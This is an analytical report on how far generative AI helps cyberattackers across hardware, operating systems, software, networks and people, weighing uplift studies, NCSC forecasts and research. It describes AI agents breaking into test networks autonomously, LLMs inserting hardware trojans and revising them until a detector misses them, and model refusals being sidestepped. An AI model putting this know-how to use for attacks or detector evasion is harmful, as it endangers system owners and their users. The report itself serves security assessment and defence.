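# Generative AI in cyberattacks on hardware, operating systems, software, networks and people: what has been proposed and how much it helps attackers

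## The five layers, and how a generative model can enter an attack

A cyberattack is a deliberate attempt to enter a computer system, copy or alter its data, or stop it working, without the owner's permission. Most attackers want money, according to *A Survey on Offensive AI Within Cybersecurity* (2024), though some pursue a political cause or just want to do damage. Since the release of ChatGPT in 2022, researchers, companies and governments have tried to work out how much attackers are helped by generative models, which are AI systems that produce new text, code, sound, images or data resembling what they learned from. A large language model (LLM), the kind inside ChatGPT, is a generative model that works on text and code.

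*Exploiting AI for Attacks* (Schröer, Pajola and colleagues, 2025) traces the first research on using AI in attacks to 2008, when machine learning was used to crack CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters that websites use to keep out automated visitors. That was predictive AI, which classifies or forecasts, as a spam filter does. The paper also distinguishes attacks that use AI from attacks on AI, such as corrupting the data a model learns from. This report covers the first kind, specifically the use of generative models to attack machines, networks and people.

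### Five layers of a computer system

When somebody pays a bill from a laptop in a café, the hardware layer is the laptop's chips and firmware, the built-in software that starts the device and runs its parts. An attacker at this layer might record how much power a chip draws while it handles a secret key, then work out the key from the pattern. A side channel is an unintentional leak of this kind, for example through power use or timing.

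The operating system, such as Windows or Linux, runs on top of the hardware. Its core, the kernel, has full control over the machine. Attacks on this layer often start from an ordinary account and try to gain administrator rights, which is called privilege escalation. The browser and the bank's website belong to the software layer, where attackers look for mistakes in other people's programs or write malicious programs (malware), such as ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

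The café's Wi-Fi and the lines beyond it form the network, which an attacker can scan for machines that respond. The last layer is the user, who in a phishing attack may receive an email that looks like the bank's and type a password into a fake page.

A real attack may need methods from several layers. Stuxnet, malware that predates generative AI, destroyed about 1,000 Iranian uranium centrifuges by changing their speed while the operators' monitors showed normal readings. Schröer and colleagues sort by stage instead of layer, from studying the target to delivering the malware and beyond. That suits a defender who wants to interrupt an attack in progress, but layers make it easier to see what a model has to be able to reach.

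At any layer, a vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone do what the system should forbid, and an exploit is a program or procedure that uses it. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the maker does not yet know about or has not yet fixed. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes a zero-day exploit held by criminals who were planning a mass attack. It was a short program that bypassed two-factor authentication, the second check after a password, in a popular tool for administering computers over the web. The vulnerability was an exception in the tool's code that accepted something it should have checked, and the maker did not know of the flaw until Google reported it. The exploit still required a valid username and password.

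Google had "high confidence" that an AI model helped both to find this flaw and to write the exploit, the first zero-day exploit for which it had reached such a judgement. Part of its evidence was the style of the code, which had textbook formatting, long explanatory notes and an invented severity score. This style is good evidence that a model wrote the exploit, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw. For the latter, Google also relied on the type of flaw, a contradiction in the vulnerable program's logic of a kind that LLMs spot better than older scanning tools do.

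### What researchers first expected

*A Survey on Large Language Model (LLM) Security and Privacy* (Yao, Duan and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to map the field by layer. It covered 281 papers, most of them from 2023, with 83 on using LLMs to improve security, 144 on weaknesses of LLMs themselves, and 54 on offensive use. Yao, Duan and colleagues sorted the offensive papers into the five layers and placed about 60 per cent of them in the user layer (the count is 32 in one part of the survey and 33 in another).

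Yao and colleagues gave two reasons for this. LLMs had become good at human-like conversation and writing, the skills needed to deceive people. They also lacked direct access to operating systems and hardware, so at those layers they could do little beyond analysing information that somebody else had gathered. The researchers added that the threat could escalate if models gained such access.

Their numbers measure what researchers chose to write about in the first year or so of ChatGPT, which may have little to do with what attackers were doing. The numbers also depend on how the categories were drawn. The user layer includes misinformation and scientific misconduct, such as passing off a model's text as one's own paper, and neither involves breaking into anything. The network layer includes phishing, which travels over a network but works by fooling a reader, so the sections that follow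 treat it as an attack on people.

The point about access has become outdated fastest. An LLM on its own takes in text and returns text, but a programmer can write a small program that runs the model's commands on a real machine and sends the output back, so that the model can use it to write the next command. The loop repeats until the task is done or the budget runs out. The result is an AI agent, an LLM connected to tools, such as a command line, that acts in repeated steps towards a goal. It requires no change to the model. Schröer and colleagues warn against confusing an AI model with the AI system around it, and the distinction matters here because the missing access was a limitation of the systems people had built by 2023. Even then there were exceptions, and Yao and colleagues themselves described an experiment that connected an LLM to a deliberately vulnerable practice machine and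 let it run commands there.

By 2026 the difference between chatbots and agents was large. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial by the research organisation RAND in which people attempted security challenges with or without AI chatbots. These were capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player proves success by retrieving a hidden piece of text. Almost nobody finished the harder ones, even with a chatbot. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which can run commands. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. Its instructions contained no meaningful security knowledge, and the people present did little more than deal with frozen processes.

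However, the agent could act on the machines and also ran on newer models than the 2025 chatbots, so the comparison cannot show how much each difference contributed. The targets were also passive, with no defender watching. The older limit still partly applies at the hardware layer, because an agent cannot attach a measuring probe to a chip from a command line, and somebody still has to get hold of the device.

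### Adviser, producer, component, agent

Schröer and colleagues distinguish between misusing a general chatbot as an assistant and building and training an AI tool for one narrow purpose, which takes expertise, data and computing power. For generative models, it is more useful to classify uses by who or what carries out each step of the attack, which gives four roles a model can play.

The model's most modest role is adviser. The attacker asks it questions and does the work. Google Threat Intelligence Group found this to be the most common use among the attackers it tracks. They use the model for research and troubleshooting, much as ordinary users do. Some asked for the staff hierarchy of a large company's finance or security department, which helps them choose whom to deceive.

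As a producer, the model makes something that the attacker then uses, such as an email, a cloned voice or a piece of malware, and has no further part in the attack. Google's analysts found large amounts of idle LLM-generated code in CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, two malware families aimed at Ukrainian organisations. The code was apparently there to make the programs look harmless. LONGSTREAM, for example, checked the computer's daylight-saving setting 32 times.

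Malware can also query a generative model while running on the victim's device. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2025) reported malware in active operations that used a model to change its behaviour as it ran. A later example, PROMPTSPY, runs on Android phones. It sends a description of the screen to one of Google's Gemini models and receives an instruction about where to tap. Such malware depends on its connection to the model, and Google disabled the accounts and other assets behind PROMPTSPY. A company cannot cut off access in this way to an open-weight model, because anyone can download its trained parameters and run them.

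The agent carries out steps itself. ITPro, reporting on Google research, described a criminal who used a coding chatbot, a simple prompt and a set of written instructions to plan, build and run the theft of thousands of login credentials in under six hours. An "agentic offensive framework", a term in the title of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), is software that lets AI agents search for weaknesses and attack with little human direction. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026 and concluded that skill at orchestration, rather than technical skill, now separates the dangerous actors from the rest.

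One attack can involve several roles, and the criminal in ITPro's account got planning, code and execution from the same kind of system. The distinction between roles still matters when judging evidence, because a person has to read an adviser's answers and act on them. That person's time and skill limit what the advice can achieve, and using an agent loosens both limits.

### Measuring the help: uplift

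Knowing that an attacker used AI does not reveal whether the AI helped. The attacker might have succeeded anyway, with search engines, manuals and the attack programs that already circulate. The usual name for the difference AI makes is uplift:

uplift = P(success with AI) − P(success without AI)

P stands for probability. If 10 per cent of a group complete a task without AI and 25 per cent of a similar group complete it with AI, the uplift is 15 percentage points. Uplift can be zero, or negative if the model wastes people's time or misleads them.

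Other writers use "uplift" differently, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists several conflicting uses. RAND has counted any gain in human performance from access to AI. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has reserved the term for harmful tasks and bad actors. OpenAI rarely used the word, and when it did, it meant the improvement from one version of a model to the next, which involves no human comparison. Two organisations' "uplift" figures for the same model may therefore not be comparable.

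Even with one definition, an uplift figure applies only to a particular group and task, so "the uplift of GPT-5" is an incomplete phrase. In the RAND trial, for example, the completion rate on the easiest chain of attack steps was 18 percentage points higher with AI among novices and 5 points higher among technically trained people, although the trial's uplift estimates were generally too uncertain to rule out chance. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends treating a single trial as evidence about one configuration of people, task and AI system.

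A capability score measures how far a model gets by itself, not how much it helps an attacker, which is called uplift. UK AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models on two cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks built for testing attack and defence. One range required a 32-step attack on a corporate network, the other a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. An expert who would have completed the attack anyway gains no uplift from a model that can also complete it, though the expert may save time. For a novice who would certainly have failed, the uplift could come close to the agent's own success rate, provided that the novice can set the agent up and point it at the target. An agent's capability score is therefore close to its uplift mainly for the least skilled attackers.

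### From uplift to harm

Uplift is not a measure of harm either, because harm also depends on how often people attack and what each success costs the victim. A simple way to put the three together is:

expected harm = attempts × success rate × loss per success

In a hypothetical example, criminals attempt a fraud 1,000 times, 2 per cent of the attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $5,000. The 20 victims lose $100,000 in total. The table shows how that total changes when AI changes one part of the calculation.

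| What changes | Attempts | Success rate | Loss per success | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000 | 2% | $5,000 | $100,000 |
| Success rate doubles | 1,000 | 4% | $5,000 | $200,000 |
| Attempts rise tenfold | 10,000 | 2% | $5,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Attempts rise tenfold, success rate falls | 10,000 | 0.5% | $5,000 | $250,000 |

Doubling the success rate from 2 to 4 per cent doubles the loss, although the uplift is only two percentage points. From a starting rate of 40 per cent, the same two points would increase the loss by only 5 per cent. If attempts rise tenfold at an unchanged success rate, victims lose ten times as much but uplift per attempt is zero, so a trial that measured only successes per attempt would miss the entire increase. In the last row, each attempt becomes less effective, perhaps because filters learn to recognise the fraud, but total harm still rises.

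*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses a fuller version of this calculation. It splits attempts into the number of attackers and the attempts each one makes per year, which separates new recruits from existing criminals who work faster. It also names the ways AI can raise the total. Efficacy uplift is a higher chance of success, the quantity defined above. Volume uplift is an increase in the number of attacks. Target uplift is the ability to attack larger, richer or better defended victims, which raises the loss per success.

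Their models also break the success rate into the steps of an attack, which helps explain why impressive AI assistance can matter little. Suppose an attack has three steps that succeed 80, 50 and 5 per cent of the time, each assuming the previous step worked. Multiplying these gives an overall success rate of 2 per cent. If AI makes the first step certain, the overall rate rises only to 2.5 per cent, but if AI raises the last step's success rate from 5 to 10 per cent, the overall rate doubles to 4 per cent.

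Murray and colleagues applied the method to nine kinds of attack. In seven, estimated harm was higher with the AI of the time than with little or no AI, and no single factor accounted for most of the rise. The estimates relied on judgements from nine security experts, who assessed the effect of AI for one scenario, and from LLMs simulating experts, which were used at larger scale. The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities of success. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures.

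## Three views of how much generative AI helps attackers

People who study AI-assisted attacks agree on many facts but disagree about how much attackers gain. Some hold that generative AI makes familiar attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent but adds nothing new. Others see a step change, in which unskilled people get access to expert work and the best models do original research. Sceptics reply that nobody has shown a net gain for attackers, because defenders use the same tools. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that advises organisations on computer security, expressed the first view on 24 November 2026 and the second a week later.

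### Familiar attacks, faster and cheaper

In its November post, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), it also found that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". The tools that the AI agents ran also gave a typical attacker no new capability.

Attacks had become cheaper and easier. Attackers had adopted agentic offensive frameworks, originally designed for authorised test attacks, and ran them on cheap open-weight models or through access bought from illegal resellers. The NCSC judged that, compared with a human attacker without such a framework, these systems work faster, search exhaustively, learn immediately from their failures and cost little to run at scale. In minutes, an agent can now find a forgotten key or an unprotected connection between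 programs that might once have gone unnoticed for years.

Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, had made the same argument at the launch of the agency's annual review on 3 November. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) quotes his warning of a possible "unprecedented rise in the number of cyber incidents". He said this would be because attackers could now find and exploit, on a huge scale, weaknesses that organisations had tolerated for too long, "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us".

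Generative AI can help attackers without giving them anything new. On this view, most of the increase in harm comes from a larger number of attempts. The NCSC wrote of "an uplift in capability". It said that ordinary good practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen, but that organisations which neglect the basics now have less room for error.

Some evidence from frontier models, the most capable ones, supports the same view. Over the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security evaluations. According to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026), most of them got in by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials.

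There are two reasons not to read too much into the lack of novelty. First, attackers tend to use the easiest method that works, and they have little need for anything cleverer as long as forgotten keys are plentiful. The ordinary attacks of autumn 2026 are therefore weak evidence of the most a model could do. Second, the NCSC's evidence comes from attacks that somebody noticed. Current frameworks generate a lot of suspicious activity and are easy to detect, but the agency warned that later ones might be stealthier. The NCSC would be less likely to learn of a stealthy attack that used a new technique.

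### A step change

The second view combines a claim about novices with a claim about experts, and the evidence for each is different.

The claim about novices comes from RAND's research in June 2026, in which a coding agent solved security challenges that most people using chatbots had failed to solve. Sperisen and colleagues explain that a "script kiddie", a mocking name for an attacker who runs other people's programs but can't write them, used to need a more skilled programmer to prepare the malicious code, even when the flaw was already public. An agent can write and run that code on demand. The researchers think it reasonable to assume that unskilled novices can exploit many unpatched systems "very soon, if not now". Installing an agent may still daunt some people, but a chatbot can help them. The models used in the research were also on general release, unlike Anthropic's restricted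 Mythos Preview, which was getting most of the attention at the time.

This is consistent with the NCSC's November findings. The NCSC was writing about the typical attacker, and meant that the weaknesses were not new to the world. RAND was writing about people who had lacked the skill to be attackers at all, and to them even a method that experts have used for ten years is new. However, RAND's researchers ran the agent themselves, so they inferred what novices could do from what the agent could do with very simple instructions. That is a fairly small step, but it is weaker evidence than watching novices succeed.

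The main statement of the claim about experts is the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), the post of 1 December. It followed a UK AISI test in which two OpenAI models took over Zero Energy, a hardened simulated company network, without human help. The NCSC called this "a significant step up in cyber capability" (quoted in KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, 2026). AISI had not planted a way in, so the models had to find one. Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes how they formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, drawing on cryptography and operating system internals. AISI had not seen this behaviour in any of its earlier ranges. It concluded in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that cyber capability had advanced rapidly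 since April.

If security research of this kind counts as something new, then the best models do more than speed up familiar attacks, at least in a laboratory. The NCSC went further, calling it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some British company networks, especially those that fall short of the official security standards Cyber Essentials and the Cyber Assessment Framework.

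It also cautioned that the result was not "proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today" and that such attacks would probably be detectable. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and no security team was watching the network. But AISI also called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", and Zorz notes that a bigger budget, better supporting software or a human guide could improve the results. AISI measured the models' capability but not how much they would help a human attacker.

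### No net gain shown

A sceptic can accept all of these findings and still doubt that generative AI has helped attackers more than defenders. Much of the material supporting this doubt comes from people who are themselves worried about AI-assisted attacks.

Known vulnerabilities have surged, but as of early November, Martin reports, experts had not seen a corresponding rise in exploitation. In September, too, software makers had been issuing patches at record rates for months without a comparable rise in attacks. Horne said in November that major technology providers were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand in a month. Officials treat the surge as evidence that AI is transforming cyber operations, but these flaws have been reported and fixed, and attackers can no longer use them against anyone who has installed the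 update.

The patches also carry a risk, because publishing a fix reveals to attackers that a flaw exists. Every organisation that has not yet installed the fix must then do so before attackers exploit the flaw. A large number of patches therefore helps a company that updates overnight but may endanger one that updates twice a year.

The sceptic's second complaint is that a rise in AI-assisted attacks need not mean a rise in attacks overall. The NCSC's "marked rise" is open to this objection, because some of those attackers would presumably have attacked anyway with older tools. The new frameworks are also noisy, which makes their attacks easier to spot and to attribute to AI. Selective reporting could therefore exaggerate the effect of AI, although some of its effect could also be hidden because quiet attacks go unnoticed.

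Laboratory tests have a related gap. Sperisen and colleagues point out that AI may also be strengthening defenders, which "offense-only evaluations" leave out. A test in which an agent breaks into a passive machine doesn't show whether the agent could still break in after the machine's owner had used a similar agent to find and fix its vulnerabilities.

Defenders have access to similar models. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* introduced joint work with the NCSC on using AI to harden systems, investigate threats and automate the response. The stated aim was to help organisations "retain a defender advantage", which assumes that defenders already have an advantage. A guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, suggests that if both sides can use comparable tools to find vulnerabilities, the advantage would move to areas where people still add something that AI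 does not, such as niche skills, operations against physical equipment, or insiders.

Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture and a co-author of its 24 November post, disagrees about which side gains more. In September, Chismon argued that AI would help attackers more than defenders, at least in the short term, because defenders could not yet use it as freely. Ideas for autonomous defence were not mature enough to rely on. If an attacker's agent breaks something, the attacker can usually move on to another target, but a hospital has a serious problem if its defensive agent shuts down the wrong server.

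The November reports also complicate the sceptic's best evidence. On 3 November experts had seen no rise in exploitation to match the surge in flaws, yet three weeks later the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Both can be true, because the surge was in newly discovered software flaws, while the November attacks exploited familiar weaknesses, which can include an organisation's carelessness with keys and connections. In that case, attackers had gained much from cheap agents but not yet much from the new flaws.

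The third view is a good criticism of the evidence but a weaker argument that attackers have gained nothing, because nobody has measured the net effect.

### One agency, two posts

The NCSC's two posts probably differ because they concern different attackers, models and targets. The post of 24 November described what criminals and other attackers were doing with cheap, widely available models, mostly to organisations with basic weaknesses. The post of 1 December described what two of the world's most capable models did in a test, with safeguards off, against a network that specialists had hardened.

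The gap between these situations may close quickly. According to KBY Technologies, AISI estimates that open-weight models trail frontier models by four to six months, and the NCSC therefore expects them to reach comparable cyber capability during 2027. Together, the posts describe the present and a plausible near future, and they disagree less than their headlines suggest.

They also lead to much the same advice. The NCSC acknowledged on 1 December that its recommendations were not new. It advised organisations to take unnecessary systems off the internet, replace those that nobody can patch or monitor, and install fixes "within hours (rather than days)".

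The three views still differ on what a well-run organisation should expect. If AI only finds old weaknesses faster, an organisation without such weaknesses is about as safe as before. If AI can work out its own route through a hardened network, good practice reduces the risk but no longer removes most of it. The Zero Energy result favours the second possibility, but nobody was defending that network, so it poorly represents a well-run organisation.

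### What the NCSC had forecast

The NCSC began publishing forecasts about AI in January 2024. Its report *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* grades how much analysts expected AI to help three groups of attackers over the two years after publication. From lowest to highest, the grades are "minimal uplift", "moderate uplift", "uplift" and "significant uplift". They are judgements about capability, not measured differences in success rates.

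| Task | Highly capable states | Other capable states, companies selling to states, organised crime | Less-skilled criminals, hackers-for-hire, hacktivists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studying the target | Moderate | Moderate | Uplift |
| Deceiving people, phishing, passwords | Uplift | Uplift | Significant, from a low base |
| Malware and exploits | Realistic possibility of uplift | Minimal | Moderate, from a low base |
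| Moving through a network once inside | Minimal | Minimal | None |
| Copying data out | Uplift | Uplift | Uplift |

The analysts expected AI to help most with deceiving people, and novices to gain most from that help. They were less clear about malware and exploits. Their table shows a moderate uplift for novices there, but they wrote in the text that any limited uplift would highly likely be restricted to already capable attackers.

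The prediction that novices would gain nothing in moving through a network held for roughly the two years it covered, which ended in January 2026. In April, AISI reported that a model had, for the first time, completed an earlier, easier range, which simulated an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The analysts had also assumed that there would be no breakthrough in "transformative AI" in that time, and advised keeping that assumption under review.

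By May 2025 the emphasis had moved from people to software. In *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, the NCSC expected the most significant development to come from AI that helps find vulnerabilities and write exploits. It still expected AI to improve existing techniques rather than create new ones. The time between the disclosure of a flaw and its exploitation had already shrunk to days, and the NCSC was almost certain that AI would shorten it further. It also expected a "digital divide" between systems that kept pace with AI-enabled threats and a large number that did not, and saw only a remote chance that everyone would have AI for defence by 2027.

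A 2025 forecast that the development of fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks was unlikely before 2027 now looks doubtful. The analysts wrote that skilled people would have to stay involved, though they added that "technical surprise is likely". In Zero Energy, two models gained control of a hardened network with no person involved after the start. They did alone a good deal of the work that the forecast assigned to human experts. The result does not refute the forecast, because an end-to-end attack continues after the attacker gains control, and AISI did not test whether the models could avoid detection, keep their access or do damage in a live network.

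The NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026) extended the agency's projections to 2028. The agency's annual review from the same autumn kept the older framework. In a chapter of that review, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC judged that AI was unlikely to change what hostile actors want but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency.

The NCSC's warnings about critical infrastructure, such as power and water, became blunter. In 2025 it saw a "realistic possibility" that critical systems would become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027 if defences did not improve. In *Cyber chief* (2026), it announced that Britain was facing AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. The second statement is a headline, not a graded judgement, so comparing the two does not show exactly how far the agency's estimate moved. On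 1 December the NCSC added that any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier was probably out of date, which includes its own forecast of May 2025.

### Where the views part

The three views lead to different answers to six questions.

If generative AI only speeds up familiar attacks, its effects should be concentrated where weaknesses are common and well documented, as in web services and unpatched programs. Attacks on chips, firmware and kernels, which have required rare expertise, would remain the work of specialists. If AI is a step change, it should also help attackers at those layers, and do more than help them read technical documentation faster.

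Whether AI can complete an attack alone is a separate question, because a model might do one difficult step very well and fail to connect it to the next. In the tests so far, nobody defends the machine or network, and the test ends once the model gains control of it. Tests on a network with active defenders would give more convincing evidence, as would a real attack in which investigators could establish how much the humans did.

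Generative AI could help attackers deceive people more effectively or with less effort, and may well do both. The NCSC noted in 2024 that generative models remove the spelling and translation mistakes that often give phishing away. More convincing messages would raise the success rate, whereas saving effort would only let attackers make more attempts. Experiments that compare human and AI-written messages can separate the two effects.

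How capable AI makes novices may depend on whether they use the model as an adviser, as in RAND's trial with chatbots, or hand the whole task to an agent. It also depends on what "capable" means, because solving a practice challenge is easier than choosing a victim, staying hidden and collecting the money.

If an effect of this size exists, it should eventually show up in real attacks. But counting incidents that involved AI cannot establish whether it does, because researchers can only estimate how many attacks would have happened without AI.

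The final question is whether defenders gain as much from AI as attackers do. An average could mislead by hiding differences between organisations. Suppose AI halves the number of successful attacks on the 20 per cent of organisations that use it well and doubles the number on the rest. If every organisation started with the same risk, total successful attacks would rise by 70 per cent.

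## Hardware and firmware: side channels, tampered chip designs and boot software

Chips and firmware looked like the layer where a text model could help attackers least. The lack of access that Yao and colleagues noted in 2023 mattered most at this layer, because an attacker may need the device itself, measuring equipment, or a job at a company that handles the chip's design before manufacture.

However, much of the remaining work is reading and writing. Attackers analyse measurements with programs, engineers describe chips in code, and firmware is a file. Researchers have tried LLMs on all three.

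### Secrets in measurements

The variations in power use that can reveal a secret key are tiny and noisy, so attackers combine many measurements. This can greatly shorten the search for the key. The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), a widely used cipher, often uses a 128-bit key, which has 2¹²⁸ possible values (about 3.4 × 10³⁸). A side channel can let an attacker test each of the key's 16 bytes separately. Each byte has only 256 possible values, so the search shrinks to 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses.

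An early attempt to use LLMs for side-channel analysis was Yaman's *AgentSCA*, a 2023 master's thesis at North Carolina State University. It compared five ways of preparing a model by testing each on ten factual questions about the subject, such as which statistical test to run first, so the scores don't measure how often attacks succeed. Asking a plain question scored 50 per cent, adding step-by-step instructions 60, further training on technical literature 80, adding worked examples to the question 90, and extra training on human ratings of the model's answers 100.

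The thesis also included two real attacks. In the first, code written by the best-prepared model recovered an AES key from fewer than 2,000 measurements. The second was an attempt to copy a neural network from Google's Edge TPU, a chip that runs such networks. The measurements revealed how many layers the network had, but the analysis could not distinguish its parameters from false matches. Yaman claims success against both targets in the introduction but concedes in the discussion that the system could not successfully attack the Edge TPU. In both cases, people ran the laboratory equipment and the model wrote analysis code.

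By 2025 a model could also do some of the laboratory work. In *Large Language Models in side-channel cryptanalysis*, Waligóra (2025) had GPT-4 build and run code on physical hardware, collect power and timing data, and analyse them. Waligóra concluded that a non-expert with an LLM could attack standard encryption libraries on small devices. This is the most direct evidence that AI might let novices attack hardware, but GPT-4 worked only "semi-autonomously", and the demonstration didn't measure how much more an attacker could do with the model than without it.

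*SCA-GPT* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) automated more of the analysis, with an agent that checks whether a device meets security standards on leakage. A version revised in September 2026 tested the agent on 13 existing sets of measurements from smart cards and other chips. Depending on the LLM used, it completed 87.7 to 94.6 per cent of the assessments, in 253 seconds on average. A plain agent completed none, which suggests that much of the success came from the 155 expert documents and specialised tools the team had added. However, the agent did not have to collect the measurements, and its task was to assess the device against the standards, not to steal a key.

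AI may also save experts time. In *Revisiting a Masked AES Side-Channel Attack in half a day with AI*, Gagnerot (2026) describes returning to the field after some years and working through an attack on a chip with two protections against leakage. Gagnerot's company, eShard, sells analysis software and had itself published the measurements used in the attack, so half a day is not the time an attacker would need with an unfamiliar device.

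Some side channels require no laboratory. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Side-Channel Analysis*, used LLM agents to look for information that iPhones leak to ordinary apps, and found 39 previously unreported ways to measure it. An app with no special permissions could identify which of 100 other apps was in use with 98.1 per cent accuracy, and which of 100 websites with 96.7 per cent. On a recent version of iOS, accuracy was still 96.5 per cent for websites and 82.0 per cent for apps, although the app test was much smaller.

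Xu and colleagues treated the LLM as an unreliable source of ideas, so they checked each proposal against the system's documentation and real measurements. The attacker still has to get a malicious app onto the victim's phone, and the attack reveals what the victim is doing rather than an encryption key. The team left out power and electromagnetic attacks, which would need different measurements and checks. Agents have found new side channels where software can take the measurements, but work on physical side channels has mostly sped up known analyses.

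### Tampered chip designs

A hardware trojan is a malicious change to a chip that stays inactive until some rare event triggers it. It might then leak data, give wrong results or shut the chip down. LLMs are relevant because engineers write a chip's design as code before a factory makes the chip.

The attacker has to be able to change that code. In *Unleashing GHOST*, Faruque, Jamieson and colleagues (2024) imagine a dishonest company that buys designs and combines them into a larger chip. The company already has the files but may lack the time to understand them, so it uses the model to do that.

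Faruque and colleagues asked three LLMs to insert three kinds of trojan into each of three chip designs. Of the 27 attempts, 14 produced a trojan that worked and survived conversion into a circuit. GPT-4 succeeded in eight of its nine attempts, Gemini 1.5 Pro in five and Llama 3 in one. The designs ran from 52 to 768 lines of code, far shorter than the code for a commercial chip.

An automated detector flagged none of the 14 trojans, and the paper reports that all of them evaded detection, but in five cases the detector failed to finish within four hours. A trojan that evades one tool can still be found in other ways. One of GPT-4's trojans had the word "trojan" in its code, and another made a memory controller 41 per cent larger, which a comparison with the original would have revealed.

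The detector had also not been trained on trojans written by an LLM. In *TrojanGYM*, Sreekumar, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an improved version on 3,536 designs containing similar trojans, made with the GHOST method, but it still missed seven of the original 14. Their headline figure of 60 per cent excludes the type of trojan that was hardest to detect.

They then ran a harder test, in which four LLMs could revise a trojan after the detector had flagged it. Evasion rose from 12.5 per cent on the first attempt to 36 per cent by the fourth. Sreekumar and colleagues count the other 64 per cent as detected, but most of those designs had failed basic checks, either because the code contained errors or because the chip no longer did its normal job. Their individual results break down as follows:

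| Model | Attempts | Failed basic checks | Caught by detector | Evaded detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 16 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.3 | 16 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 16 | 4 | 1 | 11 |
| All | 64 | 27 | 14 | 23 |

Of the 37 trojans that passed the checks, the detector caught 14, or 38 per cent. It caught 12 of the 14 in one design, a processor, but only two of the 23 in the other three designs. Claude Opus 4.5, the newest model in the test, got 11 of its 12 working trojans past the detector. A real attacker without access to the defender's detector would do worse, because the models improved by finding out when it had caught their trojans.

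Thangellamudi, Saravanan and colleagues (2026), in *CITADEL*, gave GPT-5 a map of how data moves through the design. Every trojan compiled, worked when triggered, and stayed hidden when the researchers simulated the chip with many random inputs. A person chose the type of weakness and the exact signal to attack. Random simulation is also an easy test for a trojan to pass. A million random inputs have only about a 0.1 per cent chance of setting off a trojan that responds to one input in a billion.

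Sreekumar and colleagues chose the older GPT-4 because, they wrote, GPT-5 would refuse to make a trojan. But GPT-5 made trojans for Thangellamudi's team, so its refusals look like an unreliable barrier. In a 2026 contest, the hardware security conference IEEE HOST gave teams of up to four students one week to attack a design and required that a generative AI system make every trojan.

LLMs can also look for trojans. In *TrojanWhisper* (2024), GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro found every trojan in a first test and raised no false alarms. When the researchers altered the code, Gemini still found them all, but GPT-4o found only 85.7 per cent. Both were much better at locating the trigger than at locating the malicious part it sets off.

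Such scores may overstate the models' ability when the original design is public. The organisers of a chip security contest that has drawn more than 1,600 participants since 2018 warn in *AttackonCTF* (2026) that LLM tools can find planted flaws by comparing a design with its open-source original, without the deep analysis the contest was meant to require. A company checking a supplier's secret design could not make this comparison.

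### Flaws in firmware

Firmware is the most accessible of the three targets because anyone with a copy of it can search it for flaws without a laboratory or a job in the supply chain. Exploiting a flaw may still require access to the device.

In March 2025 Microsoft described an AI-assisted search of three open-source bootloaders, the programs that start an operating system. Many computers use Secure Boot, which checks that this software is genuine before running it. An attacker who gets past the check can take control before the operating system's defences start, and can install malware that may survive reinstalling the operating system or even replacing the hard drive.

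The researchers found 20 vulnerabilities in three bootloaders. Eleven were in GRUB2, which commonly starts Linux, and nine were in U-Boot and Barebox, which run on smaller devices. They asked Security Copilot, Microsoft's AI security assistant, where flaws were likely and then had it examine one part of GRUB2. Of the five problems it ranked as most pressing, three were false alarms, one was real but not exploitable, and one was exploitable. The assistant then helped find similar code elsewhere, including in the other two bootloaders.

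Microsoft estimates that this saved its team about a week. The team also used conventional code analysis, manual review and fuzzing, which means feeding a program large numbers of unusual inputs to see whether it fails. The 20 flaws therefore came from the whole project, and Microsoft doesn't say how many the team would have missed without AI. The AI considerably helped people who could recognise the one good lead in five, but a novice might have lost the week by pursuing the other four.

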